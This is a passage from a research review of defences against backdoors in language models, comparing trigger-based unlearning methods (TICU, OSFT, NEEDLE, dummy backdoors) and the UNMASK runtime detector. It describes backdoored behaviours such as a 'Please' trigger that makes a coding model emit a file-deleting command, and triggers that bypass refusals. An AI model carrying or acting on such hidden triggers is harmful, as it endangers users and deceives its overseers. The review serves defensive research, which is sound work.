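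The triggers' shared form may partly explain the transfer, since a model could learn to ignore any three odd words in a row. In one test, the trigger for positive text was instead a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one.

Unlearning itself did little harm, with scores on three standard tests staying within about two points of the backdoored models' scores. However, Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant backdoors in a suspect model in order to remove them, and in their experiments the planting did more harm. It lowered the two Qwen models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60.3% to 54.0% and from 74.7% to 70.0%. Training on the web text probably caused the drop, and a defender who followed their procedure would have to accept it.

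### When the trigger only changes its effect

Even a known trigger can lead to a false repair. One common way to use it is gradient ascent, which trains the model to make larger errors on triggered examples that carry the attacker's label. This lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises the scores of all the others, so the trigger may simply start to produce a different wrong answer. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* calls this trigger shifting. Its method, TICU, fine-tunes the model on pairs of clean texts with and without the trigger, and minimises

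$$L_{\text{clean}}+D(p,q)+0.1\,\bigl(1-\cos(h,h')\bigr)+0.05\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary error on labelled clean text. $D(p,q)$ measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the two versions of a text, and the next term measures how much the internal representations $h$ and $h'$ differ. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ near their old values $\theta_0$. Since both versions must get the same answer, moving the trigger's effect to another class does not help.

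The tests cover only text classification, but they include language models with seven billion parameters. For Llama-2 on SST-2 with a HiddenKiller backdoor, the model classified 79.4% of triggered texts correctly after TICU, compared with 66.9% after NPO, a competing unlearning method, and 79.0% for a model retrained on clean data. Only 6.0% of triggered texts still got the attacker's label after NPO, compared with 20.0% after TICU, but NPO seems to have pushed many of the texts to the opposite label. NPO kept more accuracy on ordinary text, 96.7% compared with 94.2% for TICU.

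TICU came closer than the strongest competitor to the retrained model's accuracy on triggered text in 30 of 45 cases. The main results omit the ASR before removal, so they show how close the repaired models are to clean ones but not how much TICU changed the ASR. TICU's worst result was for Mistral on AG News, where the model still gave the attacker's label to 69.1% of texts with a HiddenKiller trigger. TICU has to estimate the trigger from suspicious training examples that a separate detector finds, and a poor estimate could explain that failure.

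Models that write text can be wrong in far more ways than classifiers can. A repaired model might stop inserting a secret key but insert some other flaw, which a search for the original key would not find.

### Finding the trigger while the model is running

A detector can also identify the trigger while the model is in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one for models that start from a blank answer and fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. In one of the paper's backdoored coding models, adding "Please" to a request makes the model output a command that deletes files.

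Their defence, UNMASK, hides each token of a prompt in turn and measures two things. The influence $I$ is how much the predicted answer changes. The second is how well the rest of the prompt explains the token, which the model can estimate because it can fill in a blank at any position. If $c$ is the probability that the model gives the token in its context, and $m$ the probability it gives the token when the whole prompt is blank, the suspicion score is

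$$I\cdot\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

Suppose that "capital" in a geography question has $c=0.3$ and $m=0.001$. The word may strongly influence the answer, but its score is only about 0.3% of that influence because the context explains the word. For a trigger with $c=0.001$ and $m=0.004$, the score is 80% of its influence.

UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts while flagging 5% of clean ones, and located the trigger correctly over 99% of the time. It then removes the backdoor by self-distillation, training the suspect model to match the predictions that a frozen copy of itself makes on clean prompts. The model being trained presumably receives those prompts with the trigger added, because matching the copy on identical input would change nothing. This requires 512 clean prompts but no answers to them. Across 40 combinations of attack, model and other settings, the average ASR fell from 95% to 1%,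 and Wang and colleagues report that the models largely kept their performance on ordinary input.

The defender does not need to know the trigger in advance but must wait until someone uses it. The scores also depend on the model's ability to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so the method does not transfer directly to ordinary language models.

### What the trigger is worth and where it could come from

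Two of the defences that Kim and colleagues tested, OSFT and plain fine-tuning, use the same 100 examples and training settings and differ only in whether the prompts contain the trigger. Against the refusal backdoors, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 92% to 100%, and OSFT left 0.5%. Knowing the trigger therefore made a small clean set effective where it had been almost useless. NEEDLE uses the trigger to avoid training altogether, though it removes refusal backdoors less completely. Dummy backdoors don't require the trigger, but the defender must know the attacker's goal, run two rounds of training and obtain 200 harmful answers.

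The most direct way to learn a trigger is from an incident report. If a user reports a prompt that produced a stolen key or an insult, the defender can look for the trigger by deleting parts of the prompt until the behaviour stops. This is simple for a fixed word but much harder for a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also points to attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. A report comes only after the backdoor has worked at least once.

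The alternative is to search the model for its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the weights can reveal one, and Kim and colleagues intend NEEDLE to be used after such a search. The search can find a working trigger without finding the attacker's exact words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Similarly, Iwahana and colleagues found that "BadMagic" made a third of harmful requests succeed in the Llama and Qwen models with a random-string backdoor, even before they planted their dummy. It is less clear whether a substitute is good enough for the repair, since NEEDLE's tests always used the exact trigger.

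A suspected trigger is easier to check than a clean set, because the defender can add it to new prompts and see whether the backdoor behaviour appears. But confirming one trigger does not show whether the model has others. Bouger and colleagues studied models with up to eight backdoors, and removing one often left several others intact.
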